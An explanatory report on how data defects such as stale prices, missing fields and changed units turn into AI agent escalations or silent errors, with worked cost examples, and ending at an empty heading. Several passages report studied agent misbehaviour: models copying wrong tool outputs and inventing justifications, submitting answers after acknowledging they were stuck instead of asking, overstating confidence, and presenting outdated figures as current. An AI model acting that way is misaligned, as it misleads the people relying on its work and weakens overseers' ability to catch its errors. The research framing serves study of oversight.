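# How input data quality affects the errors AI agents make and the human oversight they need

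## What do data quality, oversight burden and failure profile mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as placing an order or updating a record, as well as producing text. Most agents now run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, but an agent's mistakes have more direct consequences than a chatbot's. *SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) gives the example of an out-of-date price, which leads a chatbot to write a wrong sentence but leads an agent to place a wrong order and lose money.

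For most of its history, data quality concerned people who looked things up in a database and also had knowledge of their own. An experienced buyer, for example, knows that the spring price list is out of date and that one warehouse always miscounts. An agent often has only the general knowledge in its model and whatever its tools return.

Organisations that deploy agents usually keep people on hand to answer the agent's questions, check its work and fix its mistakes. Bad data takes up their time, as it did before agents existed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang and Strong, 1996) mentions a New York bank whose credit-risk database was only 60 percent complete, so everyone who used it had to double-check. Flaws in training data, and attacks that plant false data for an agent to read, are separate subjects.

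### One order, from source to action

One example of an AI agent is a purchasing agent at a company that maintains pumps. Each morning it reads a supplier record (name, delivery terms, minimum order), a price table and a stock count. It works out how many seals the company needs and sends an order through an ordering tool. A person reviews the order only if the agent asks for help or a company rule requires it. Besanson's experiment uses a closely related task, in which the cheapest quantity to order depends on the unit price.

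A data defect is a flaw in a record, its structure or its accompanying information that makes it unfit for the decision at hand. Many defects arise during data entry. *Data Cleaning* (Rahm and Do, 2000), a standard classification of such problems, gives examples such as a misspelt city, a country in the city field, and a telephone number made up of nines because the real one was unavailable.

Other defects appear when someone merges two sources. In an example from Rahm and Do, two systems each have a customer table. Kristen Smith is number 11 in one and, presumably, number 493 in the other, while number 24 refers to a different person in each. An AI purchasing agent that looked up supplier 24 in a badly merged list could send a correct order to the wrong firm.

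Delay can also cause errors. The price table is a copy of the supplier's own list, and if the copying program runs only on Mondays, an order on Saturday uses prices that are five days old. Every table and every tool also has a schema, which declares the structure of its data, including field names, types, units and permitted values. Schema drift occurs when that structure, or the meaning of a field, changes and users of the table or tool have not adapted. For example, the supplier might start quoting prices per box while the buyer's software still treats them as prices per piece.

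Finally, the tool call itself can go wrong. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) describes services that time out or fail halfway, and interfaces that return only the first page of a long result without indicating what is missing. If an order went through despite a time-out, retrying it buys the goods a second time.

It is uncertain how common these problems are. Besanson collects older figures, including a 2017 study by Nagle, Redman and Sammon in which 47% of newly created records had at least one critical error, and surveys in which organisations guessed that 17–32% of their data was inaccurate. These figures describe the data companies hold, but the few records behind one purchasing decision may be much better or much worse. Besanson found no public base rate for silent changes of unit or for plausible but wrong numbers.

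### The dimensions of data quality

Wang and Strong define high-quality data as data that are "fit for use by data consumers", and they surveyed consumers to find out what that means. A first survey, of 25 people in industry and 112 business students with work experience, produced 179 attributes. In a second, 355 business-school alumni rated the importance of 118 attributes. Statistical grouping reduced these to 20 dimensions, and a sorting exercise left 15 in four categories: intrinsic, contextual, representational and accessibility. Accuracy ranked highest among the individual attributes, but it is only one of the 15 dimensions.

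The contextual category matters most for agents because its qualities cannot be judged without knowing the task. The same record can be good enough for one decision and defective for another. Wang and Strong first placed completeness under accuracy, but moved it to the contextual category because only four of eighteen participants grouped it with accuracy, while twelve grouped it with relevance to the task.

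Five dimensions cover most of what can go wrong for the purchasing agent:

- **Accuracy**: the price in the table matches what the supplier will charge.
- **Completeness**: every field and every row that the decision needs is present.
- **Consistency**: values agree across records and follow the same format and units.
- **Timeliness**: the data are recent enough for this decision. A week-old price may do for rubber seals and be useless for copper.
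- **Provenance**: the agent, or someone, can establish where a value came from, when, and what happened to it on the way.

Traceability, the nearest equivalent to provenance in Wang and Strong's 1996 survey, ranked eleventh of twenty. They dropped it because participants did not sort it consistently into any category and did not rate it highly. Perhaps people who work with the same files every day already know where the numbers come from. Agents lack that background, and both Besanson and Zhang treat provenance as central.

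Rahm and Do classify data quality problems differently, by whether they arise in one source or between several, and by whether a better schema could prevent them. For example, a database can reject a date in month 13, but not an employee record that points to department 17 when that department exists but is the wrong one.

The current international standard for data quality is the ISO/IEC 5259 series. Part 1, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), keeps the idea of fitness for use, with quality meaning that "the data meet the organization's data requirements for a specified context". Part 2, published in November 2024, lists accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness as inherent characteristics, brings back traceability and has a separate entry for timeliness. Although the series addresses analytics and machine learning, the final draft of Part 2 includes production data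 among the things to measure, so it also covers records that a system reads in operation. European standards bodies adopted Part 2 without modification in May 2025.

### Seven bad records

The payload is the set of values in a record, such as a price, a quantity or a name. Metadata are information about those values, such as their date, source, version and units. Besanson calls a defect "metadata-borne" when the payload looks normal and only the metadata could reveal the problem.

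The records below are invented, and all concern one pump seal. The last column largely follows Besanson's map of where the evidence for each defect lies.

| Defect | What the agent reads | What is true | Where the evidence lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing field | Minimum order: blank | The supplier requires 50 | Payload |
| Malformed value | Delivery date: 30.13.2026 | No such date exists | Payload |
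| Contradiction | Price table: 4.20; supplier record: 4.70 | At most one is right | Payload, if the agent reads both |
| Stale value | Price: 4.20 | The price rose to 4.90 four months ago | Metadata: date of last update |
| Superseded record | Delivery in 5 days (version 3) | Version 4 gives 20 days | Metadata, or the newer record if it also arrives |
| Changed unit | Stock: 40 | The warehouse now counts boxes of ten | Nowhere, unless someone recorded the unit |
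| Plausible outlier | Stock: 310 | A clerk meant 130 | At best, the history of the value |

Besanson's own list has eight classes, including schema drift and duplicate vendor records with conflicting terms, but no separate class for malformed values.

Besanson found the line between payload and metadata less fixed than expected. A checker that saw only payloads caught superseded records, because the current record arrived alongside the old one and the two disagreed. It missed schema drift, which Besanson had classed in advance as visible in the payload. Whether a defect can be detected depends on the defect, what else the reader can see, and which checks it runs.

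### Loud failures and silent errors

A loud failure is a fault that produces a signal, such as an error message, a rejected order, or an empty field that the form requires. A silent error is a wrong answer or action that raises no alarm because it looks normal. Of the seven records above, the blank minimum order and the impossible date will probably cause loud failures, while the four-month-old price will probably cause a silent error.

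The claim is only probable because software between the source and the agent can turn a missing value into a false one. For example, if an import program fills blank fields with zero, the missing minimum order becomes a minimum order of zero, which is a valid number but incorrect. The telephone number made of nines is an earlier example of the same problem.

Zhang argues that when agents work with data, dangerous failures are usually silent. The query runs and the numbers look plausible, but the conclusion is unsupported. In Zhang's running example, a user asks how many accounts had a link to a given account in March. The database returns a page of 100 rows and a note that the full total is 343. An agent that counts the rows answers 100. The database supplied the fact that would have prevented the error, but nothing forced the agent to use it. In other systems, nobody recorded such a fact,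 and no model, however capable, can recover it from the rows.

Zhang also borrows three terms from dependability engineering, the study of how systems fail. A fault is a cause, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure is a wrong result delivered to the user. For the purchasing agent, the stale price is the fault, the miscalculated quantity is the error, and the bad order is the failure. The phrase "silent error" is looser and usually means the failure, in this case the bad order.

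### Escalation, oversight burden and failure profile

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when needed, to reduce risk. They describe three forms of oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person must notice an error and decide whether to override the system. In synergy, a person intervenes on bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

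Escalation is the handover of a single case, in which the agent passes the order to a person instead of placing it. The basic measure is the escalation rate, the number of escalations divided by the number of cases. Another useful measure is the share of escalations in which the person changes something, since the rest were unnecessary interruptions. If the agent escalates based on its own confidence, how well escalation works depends on the agent's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

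Oversight burden is the human time and attention that goes into handling escalations, reviewing outputs and repairing errors. Over a week or a month it comes to:

burden = (escalations × minutes each) + (reviews × minutes each) + (repairs × minutes each)

The sum understates the load because it leaves out how tired or distracted the reviewers are. It does show that a company can cut one term and raise another. For example, escalating fewer cases reduces the work of reviewing them but can leave more errors to repair later.

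A failure profile describes how many of a system's failures are caught, escalated or missed, and how much harm each kind does. Suppose two purchasing agents each fail to complete 50 of 1,000 orders correctly. The first hands 45 of those orders to a human buyer and places five incorrectly, while the second hands over five and places 45 incorrectly. Both get the same score on a test that counts only correct orders, but most companies would prefer the first agent.

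Silent errors are hard to measure because nobody logs them. A company can audit a random sample of finished orders against the original sources. Researchers can use fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting one input in a test to see how the system responds. Besanson does this by comparing the agent's order on the corrupted price with its order on the true price, under the same customer demand, so that the difference in cost reflects only the defect. Live operations seldom allow such a clean comparison, so an incident log will tend to overstate the share of failures that were loud.

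A low count of silent errors is also not enough by itself, because an agent that never acts makes none. Zhang addresses this by reporting several rates together, including coverage (the share of requests for which the system releases an output) and the unsupported-claim rate (the share of released outputs that claim more than the evidence supports). For the purchasing agent, the equivalents are the share of orders it places without help and the share of those orders that are wrong.

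The possible remedies address different parts of the failure profile. A gate is an automatic check that evidence must pass before the agent may act on it. Upstream cleaning corrects defects at or near their source, before any agent reads the data.

### Two senses of scalable oversight

The phrase "scalable oversight" comes from AI safety research. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used it for situations in which people can judge a system's behaviour but cannot do so often. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw out sweet wrappers but keep stray mobile phones. The robot could settle any single case by asking the people involved, but it cannot keep asking. They were mainly concerned with training, where a system has to learn good behaviour from limited human feedback.

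In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe scalable oversight as the problem of supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most ...". To test it, they gave non-experts hard multiple-choice questions and an unreliable AI assistant. The non-experts using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than unaided humans.

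The purchasing agent's decisions are seldom too hard for a person to judge. A competent buyer with the right documents can check any one of its orders in a few minutes, but not four thousand of them in a day. Scalable oversight also means keeping human supervision workable as the number of automated decisions grows, and data quality mostly affects this side of the problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes both that an agent may work faster than a person can review and that it may work outside the reviewer's expertise.

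Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before experts can no longer understand that output. Their evidence is that in leading open-source AI projects, code output has risen while human review comments per line have fallen. Orders and invoices are simpler to check than code, so the strain may come later in purchasing, but there too, more output per reviewer leaves less time to check each item. Bodkin et al. also know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, which may explain why so little research connects reviewers' workload to data quality.

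One common proposal is to hand most of the checking to another AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan for very capable future systems, argues that human oversight will be too expensive to apply to every action and that cheaper AI monitors can cover far more, though less accurately. Data defects limit this approach further, because a monitor that reads only the payload has no more evidence than the agent had that a price is four months old, and neither does a hurried buyer looking at the same screen.

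## How does a data defect become an escalation or a silent error?

A data defect leads to an escalation if it lowers the agent's estimate of its own accuracy enough that the agent hands the decision to a human. It leads to a silent error if it makes the agent act wrongly but leaves that estimate high.

### The escalation threshold

Suppose that reviewing an order takes $10 of a buyer's time and that a wrong order costs $40 to put right. If the purchasing agent's order has a probability p of being correct, placing it costs (1 − p) × $40 on average. Escalating it costs $10, whatever p is. The two costs are equal when p is 75%. In general, the agent should escalate when

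p < 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

The threshold is 50% when an error costs twice as much as a review, 75% at four times and 90% at ten times.

This rule dates back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derived the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an input. Researchers now call this a reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the agent only has to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

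The simple version assumes reviewers are always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption for agents that hand work to a stronger model, and the same arithmetic applies to people. The reviewer's accuracy replaces the 1 in the formula, so if buyers are right 90% of the time and an error costs as much as four reviews, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. Costs also differ between cases. The general form of Chow's rule, given in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), is to reject a case (here, escalate it) when the expected loss reaches the cost of rejecting. An agent that is equally sure of two orders may therefore be right to place a $50 order for seals and escalate a $50,000 order for pumps.

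### What eight models do

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how closely language models follow this rule. They begin with two theorems. Under the first, if an agent's estimates of its accuracy are perfectly calibrated, the threshold above is the only one that minimises expected cost. Under the second, if the estimates are all too high or too low by the same amount, expected cost rises with the size of that bias. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 15 points and uses a 75% threshold acts whenever its true accuracy is above 60%. In the example above, an order with a 60% chance of being right costs $16 on average to place and $10 to review.

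The experiments used yes-or-no predictions taken from records of real human decisions:

- whether a hotel guest would cancel (119,390 bookings)
- whether a lender would approve a loan (20,000 applications)
- whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic (159,686 comments)
- which of two films a user would rate higher (a million ratings)

A fifth set, of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, served as a robustness check, and the models escalated at least 68% of those.

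Each model made a prediction, then saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The prompt normally indicated how accurate a prediction was likely to be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied this figure to find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below shows the cost ratio for which each threshold would be right.

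| Model | Implicit threshold | Right if an error costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no ratio |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no ratio |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. The thresholds are approximate, because the line is straight and several models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose. Still, they differ widely between models, and neither model size nor family predicts them. The larger Qwen model had a much higher threshold than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini had a much lower threshold than GPT-5-nano. A company that changed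 models could see its escalations multiply or almost vanish even if its data stayed the same.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy statement and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. Of 304 combinations of model and condition, 201 showed overconfidence. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments, so no single threshold can correct both errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) had already shown that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of input.

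Telling a model how bad an error is relative to a review helped most when the model also reasoned at length. When one error counted as much as four reviews, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating 62.0% of the time. Stating this ratio in the prompt raised that to 63.9%, and letting the model reason at length left it almost unchanged at 61.9%, but doing both raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7% to 75.8% with the ratio, 73.2% with reasoning and 87.1% with both.

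Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked best. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the prompt, work out the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of a review. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film ratings, which it had not been trained on.

But the trained model depended on the accuracy statement, which is a piece of metadata. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju left it out, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error was penalized as much as four reviews. The model still applied the rule it had learned in training and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

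### Why a gap lowers confidence and a wrong value does not

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did not corrupt any records. The effect of a missing value on confidence is clearest in work on conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives each prediction an interval meant to contain the true value a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, asked how wide an honest interval must be when some inputs are missing. For a linear model with normally distributed inputs and noise, the answer for a 90% interval is

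width = 2 × 1.645 × √(variance due to the missing inputs + variance of the noise)

The first variance is zero when every input is present. It is largest when the missing inputs strongly affect the outcome and are hard to predict from the remaining inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024) develops the same idea, that uncertainty grows as fewer variables are observed.

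Suppose the purchasing agent predicts weekly demand for seals from the number of pumps due for service. When it has the pump count, its predictions have a standard deviation of 10 seals, so the 90% interval is 16 seals either way. If an order counts as correct when it is within 20 seals of true demand, the agent is right about 95% of the time and should act.

Suppose the pump count is blank, and not knowing it adds a standard deviation of 24. The total standard deviation becomes √(24² + 10²) = 26. The interval widens to 43 seals either way, and the chance of a correct order drops to 56%. That is below 75%, so an agent that calculates this will escalate.

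Suppose instead that a clerk mistypes the pump count, which makes the prediction 30 seals too high. The interval moves with the prediction but stays as narrow as before, because no input is missing. The agent therefore still estimates that it is right 95% of the time and places the order, although it is actually right about 16% of the time.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, gives two reasons for a model to do so. One is ambiguity, where the model cannot tell which answer is right, often because an input is missing. The other is novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data, for example because a sensor has broken. A plausible wrong value gives the model neither reason to decline. The mistyped pump count, for example, is an ordinary number in a range where the agent usually predicts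 well.

Shaikh simulated a junior agent that reads a stream of signals about whether it is going to succeed and escalates when they look bad. Shaikh then gave some of the failing cases the signals of successful ones. As the share of such cases rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A manager who watched only escalations would have thought performance was improving.

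Many data systems also fill blanks with estimates, a practice called imputation, which hides the gap from the agent. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) filled in all the missing values in a synthetic dataset, then used a standard method to build intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so 90.6% of the time on average, but only 61.8% of the time for the worst combination of missing inputs. An agent that received the completed table would have no sign that some rows were much less reliable. Zaffran and colleagues recommend telling the model which values were missing, although they found that this alone does not guarantee correct intervals for every combination.

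### Language models follow this pattern only partly

A formula requires a statistical method to widen its interval, but nothing forces a language model to do the same. A language model also has more options than acting or escalating. *AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of how agents behave on everyday tasks, lists five responses to a missing fact: ask and wait, ask while carrying on, carry on with a stated assumption, carry on with an unstated one, or leave out the work that depended on the fact. An unstated assumption hides the gap, so any error it causes is silent.

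Agents often answer without asking for the information they lack. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed several necessary facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks, or made them vague, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated human. On the database tasks, four leading models of early 2026 passed 86–91% of tasks when they had all the information and 5–39% when they had to ask for it. In 45% of one category of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted an answer instead of asking.

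More recent models ask clarifying questions only slightly more often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 53% concerned something the user had already said and only 24% concerned something the user had left out.

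A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to when it needs human input. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions. Warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete barely changed the models' confidence. This is weak evidence of a fault, because the questions themselves were unchanged and the models answered them about as well as before. In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced the right answer with "insufficient information", and the models chose that option only 16–38% of the time. GPT-5 chose it in 19% of cases, although its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, so it seems to have detected a problem but usually answered anyway.

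Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested escalation directly in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*. They wrote 40 healthcare scenarios, each in several versions where the information was complete, missing, contradictory, out of date or late. The best of their five small open models chose an acceptable action in 97% of complete cases, 69% of cases with a missing fact and 78% of cases with a contradiction. It also did so in 94% of out-of-date cases, but those records included the newer fact as well, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would perform with only the old one.

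The models' average stated confidence was between 83% and 95%, and it hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. When Zheng and colleagues tuned a rule that escalated on low confidence alone, the best version never changed any model's action. Rules based on signs of missing information, contradiction or danger in the text did much better, but they depended on exact wording. They recognised all 30 phrases they were written to match and none of 30 paraphrases. Telling the models to be careful had mixed effects. Gemma-3-4B made 52% of the required escalations, down from 64%, because it more often asked for clarification instead.

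Those models are far smaller than the best current ones, and a single author decided which actions were correct. But the finding about confidence also appears in frontier models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of one narrow task, the stated confidence of five out of six frontier models was not a useful guide to whether they were right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer when it is their own than when it comes from a user, largely regardless of whether it is correct. That is a problem for any design in which an agent drafts an order and then judges whether it needs review.

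Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. An agent with this bias would interrupt people over easy cases and act on hard ones without asking, which is the opposite of what its overseers need.

Training can reduce these faults. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training of a small model, Llama-3-8B, cut the share of its wrong answers in which it had more than 50% confidence from 84.8% to 13.3% on one set of questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, and training on either programming or database tasks alone improved its performance on the other. Better calibration should help mainly with defects that leave some trace in what the agent reads.

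### A worked example

In this illustrative example, an agent handles 10,000 cases a day, of which 300 have visible defects, 200 contain plausible wrong values and 9,500 are clean. It escalates 90% of the cases with visible defects, 10% of those with plausible wrong values and 2% of the clean ones. When it acts on a defective case, it is wrong 60% of the time. It makes no mistakes on clean cases, and reviewers always decide correctly.

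Escalations total 270 + 20 + 190 = 480 a day. The agent acts on the remaining 30 visible defects and 180 plausible ones, and 60% of those 210 actions are wrong, so there are 126 silent errors a day. Plausible wrong values cause 108 of these errors, although they are less common than visible defects and cause only 20 of the escalations.

The company is considering three measures:

- **(a)** repair 80% of the visible defects at source
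- **(b)** install a gate that sends 80% of the plausible wrong values to reviewers
- **(c)** repair those same 80% of plausible wrong values at source

The last two columns give the combined daily burden of reviews and errors, expressed as an equivalent number of reviews, and exclude the cost of the measure itself.

| Measure | Escalations | Silent errors | Cost if an error costs 4 reviews | Cost if an error costs 10 reviews |
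| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 480 | 126 | 984 | 1,740 |
| (a) Repair visible defects | 269 | 112 | 715 | 1,385 |
| (b) Gate for plausible wrong values | 624 | 40 | 782 | 1,020 |
| (c) Repair plausible wrong values | 467 | 40 | 626 | 863 |

The three measures affect silent errors and reviewers' work differently, although all could be described as improving data quality. Repairing visible defects removes almost half of the reviewers' work but few of the silent errors. The gate prevents most of the silent errors but gives reviewers 30% more work. Repairing plausible wrong values prevents just as many silent errors and leaves the reviewers' load almost unchanged, because those cases seldom reached them. The gate is better than repairing visible defects once an error costs more than about five reviews.

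The result for the gate is optimistic because it assumes that the gate never stops a clean case. The text-matching rules that Zheng and colleagues tested escalated 7–17% of the cases that did not need escalation. At 7%, this gate would trigger about 650 more reviews a day, more than doubling its total.

The 90% escalation rate for visible defects is probably optimistic too, since the agents in the previous section seldom asked for missing facts. If the agent escalated only 30% of visible defects, the day would produce 300 escalations and 234 silent errors before any repair. Repairing 80% of the visible defects would reduce escalations to 233 and silent errors to 133. The less reliably an agent escalates visible defects, the more silent errors repairing them prevents.

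Better calibration alone would not remove the errors caused by plausible wrong values. Suppose the agent cannot tell those 200 cases from the 9,500 clean ones. If it acts on all 9,700, it gets 120 wrong and is right 98.8% of the time. If it reported 98.8% confidence in each case, it would be perfectly calibrated, and under the threshold rule it should act on all of them. Escalating them all would be worthwhile only if preventing one error justified more than about 80 reviews. Shaikh points out that an estimate can be well calibrated on average and still ignore information that would separate good cases from bad. Here the agent does not have that information, so someone must either supply it, for example as a date or a unit, or correct the value.

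### Errors over several steps

The example treats each case as one decision, but most agents take several steps. If each of the purchasing agent's five steps (three lookups, a calculation and the order itself) has a 5% chance of going wrong, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one goes wrong is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

With ten steps it is 40%.

Errors at different steps are often not independent, because several steps may rely on the same record. If one out-of-date price causes all the errors, the five steps fail in the same 5% of cases, and the overall chance of an error is 5%. If no two steps ever fail in the same case, the overall chance is 25%. Compared with independent errors, dependence can therefore raise the total slightly or lower it a great deal.

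GPT-5.4 probably noticed most of the gaps in some of the database tasks built by Trinh and colleagues and almost none in others. Each task contained three to five gaps, and a model had to resolve all of them to pass. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 22.7% of the gaps. If it had noticed each gap independently, it would have found every gap in only about 2% of tasks, even with the three attempts it was allowed, but it passed 17.3%. Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without asking.

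Errors that occur together affect fewer cases, but they are harder to catch. An agent that checks its total against the price it read earlier will find that the two agree, because both come from the same bad record. If it treats the agreement as new evidence, it becomes more confident without good reason. Shaikh simulated a version of this in which successive signals were correlated but the agent treated them as independent. The agent became overconfident because it counted the same evidence more than once, though its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 95.6% instead of 95.8%. Shaikh also shows that small errors in how an agent weighs each signal can, in the worst case, add up in proportion to the number of steps, and recommends recalibrating the estimate at every step.

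Later steps sometimes expose an earlier mistake. The ordering system may reject an order that has a wrong supplier number, which turns a silent error into a visible failure, but a wrong price usually passes through every remaining step undetected.

Errors in different cases can also be related, because one defect can affect many cases. If a warehouse starts counting in boxes instead of pieces, every order that uses its stock count is wrong from then on. An average of 126 silent errors a day could therefore mean about 126 every day, or very few for weeks and then more than a thousand at once.

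## Do agents notice when a tool returns wrong data?

Agents usually notice when a tool returns an error message, but they often miss a wrong value in a reply that looks normal. Most of the evidence comes from fault injection, in which researchers alter a tool's reply before it reaches the agent and compare the run with one in which every tool worked.

### A broken calculator

In an early experiment of this kind, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024, *Tools Fail*) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator result they had made wrong by replacing a digit, adding or removing digits, or reversing the sign. The models tended to copy the wrong result and make up a justification for it. Their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than without a calculator.

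A warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. With step-by-step reasoning, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%. The models also did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's result, and GPT-4 was right in 91–97% of those cases. However, the warning also led the smaller models to reject many correct results.

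A calculator's output is easy to check because a model can redo the calculation or estimate the answer. Even so, whether the models spotted an error depended more on how many characters had changed than on how far off the number was, and they spotted errors much less often when the answer was above a million. An agent cannot recalculate a supplier's price or a stock count. It can only compare the value with other things it has read or with its general knowledge, such as what seals cost.

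### Error messages and wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested agents that had to notice a fault while carrying out a longer task. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test whose simulated environments include travel booking, share trading and a file system. Kraishan ran each task with no fault and with four kinds of fault:

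- **Timeout**: the tool reports that it took too long.
- **Missing tool**: the tool is no longer available, and a message says so.
- **Renamed parameter**: the tool rejects the call because it does not recognise one of the inputs.
- **Silent corruption**: the call succeeds, but a number is off by 20–60%, an item is missing from a list, or a field has the wrong content.

Six models completed 1,920 runs. Kraishan excluded 226 in which the fault never took effect, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool. A separate language model then read what each agent wrote after the tool's reply and judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. It was not told which runs contained a fault.

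| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
| --- | --- |
| Correct result | 26.8% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% |

The three faults that produce an error message call for different responses, yet agents noticed all three about equally often, in 91.3% of runs overall. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to error messages than to the content a tool returns. Timing does not explain why agents noticed timeouts more often than silent corruption, since both typically occurred at the same point in the task.

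Agents reported problems about twice as often when a value was wrong as when it was correct, so they did pay some attention to content. Some of the injected errors were fairly easy to spot, such as a fuel level that exceeded the size of the tank. A price that is four months old is harder to spot because it is still plausible.

An agent's reports of problems with tool results are a poor basis for deciding what to escalate to human reviewers. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 tool results are wrong. At Kraishan's rates, an agent would notice about 12 of the wrong results and miss eight, but it would also report a problem with about 263 (26.8%) of the 980 correct ones. If the agent escalated every report, reviewers would find a wrong value in about one case in 23, though many of the reports would probably never be escalated.

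Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found a similar divide with a wider range of faults. Their software records an agent's run with working tools, then replays it with one tool reply changed. They tested five configurations of four models on 120 scenarios covering 12 kinds of fault. The table shows the eight kinds that were not deliberate attacks, with ten scenarios each. To pass, an agent generally had to acknowledge the fault and not invent an answer. The last two columns come from a separate test on Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the models, in which software automatically repeated failed calls.

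| Fault | Average passes out of 10 | Llama, no retries | Llama, with retries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout | 8.6 | 3 | 10 |
| Server error | 9.4 | 5 | 10 |
| Permission denied | 8.8 | 3 | 10 |
| Renamed or missing field | 10.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stale value | 5.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Contradictory values | 5.2 | 6 | 7 |
| Answer to a different question | 4.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Empty result, no error | 4.2 | 1 | 2 |

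The configurations passed 92% of the scenarios in the first four rows and 47.5% of those in the last four. Without Llama, the figure for the first four rows would be almost 99%. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best on the last four but still failed 11 of 40.

Retries fixed timeouts because the second call returned the real answer. They didn't help with stale values because no error occurred to trigger a retry. Small differences in the table mean little because each fault had only ten scenarios and Llama's scores varied between runs. For example, Llama passed one scenario with an off-topic answer in the main comparison and three that way in the baseline for the retry test.

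In one scenario, agents had to give the most recent figure for India's population. Mazumder and Lia replaced the current figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, and left the year in the tool's reply. Three of the five configurations presented the 2011 figure as current. The other two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, gave the 2024 figure.

Without the year, which is a piece of metadata, the agents would have had only their general knowledge to rely on. That might be enough to check the population of India, which appears often in training data, but it wouldn't help with the price of a pump seal. Mazumder and Lia wrote the stale, contradictory, off-topic and empty scenarios themselves, and they advise readers to treat the results as a hypothesis.

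### Reasoning, reminders and recovery

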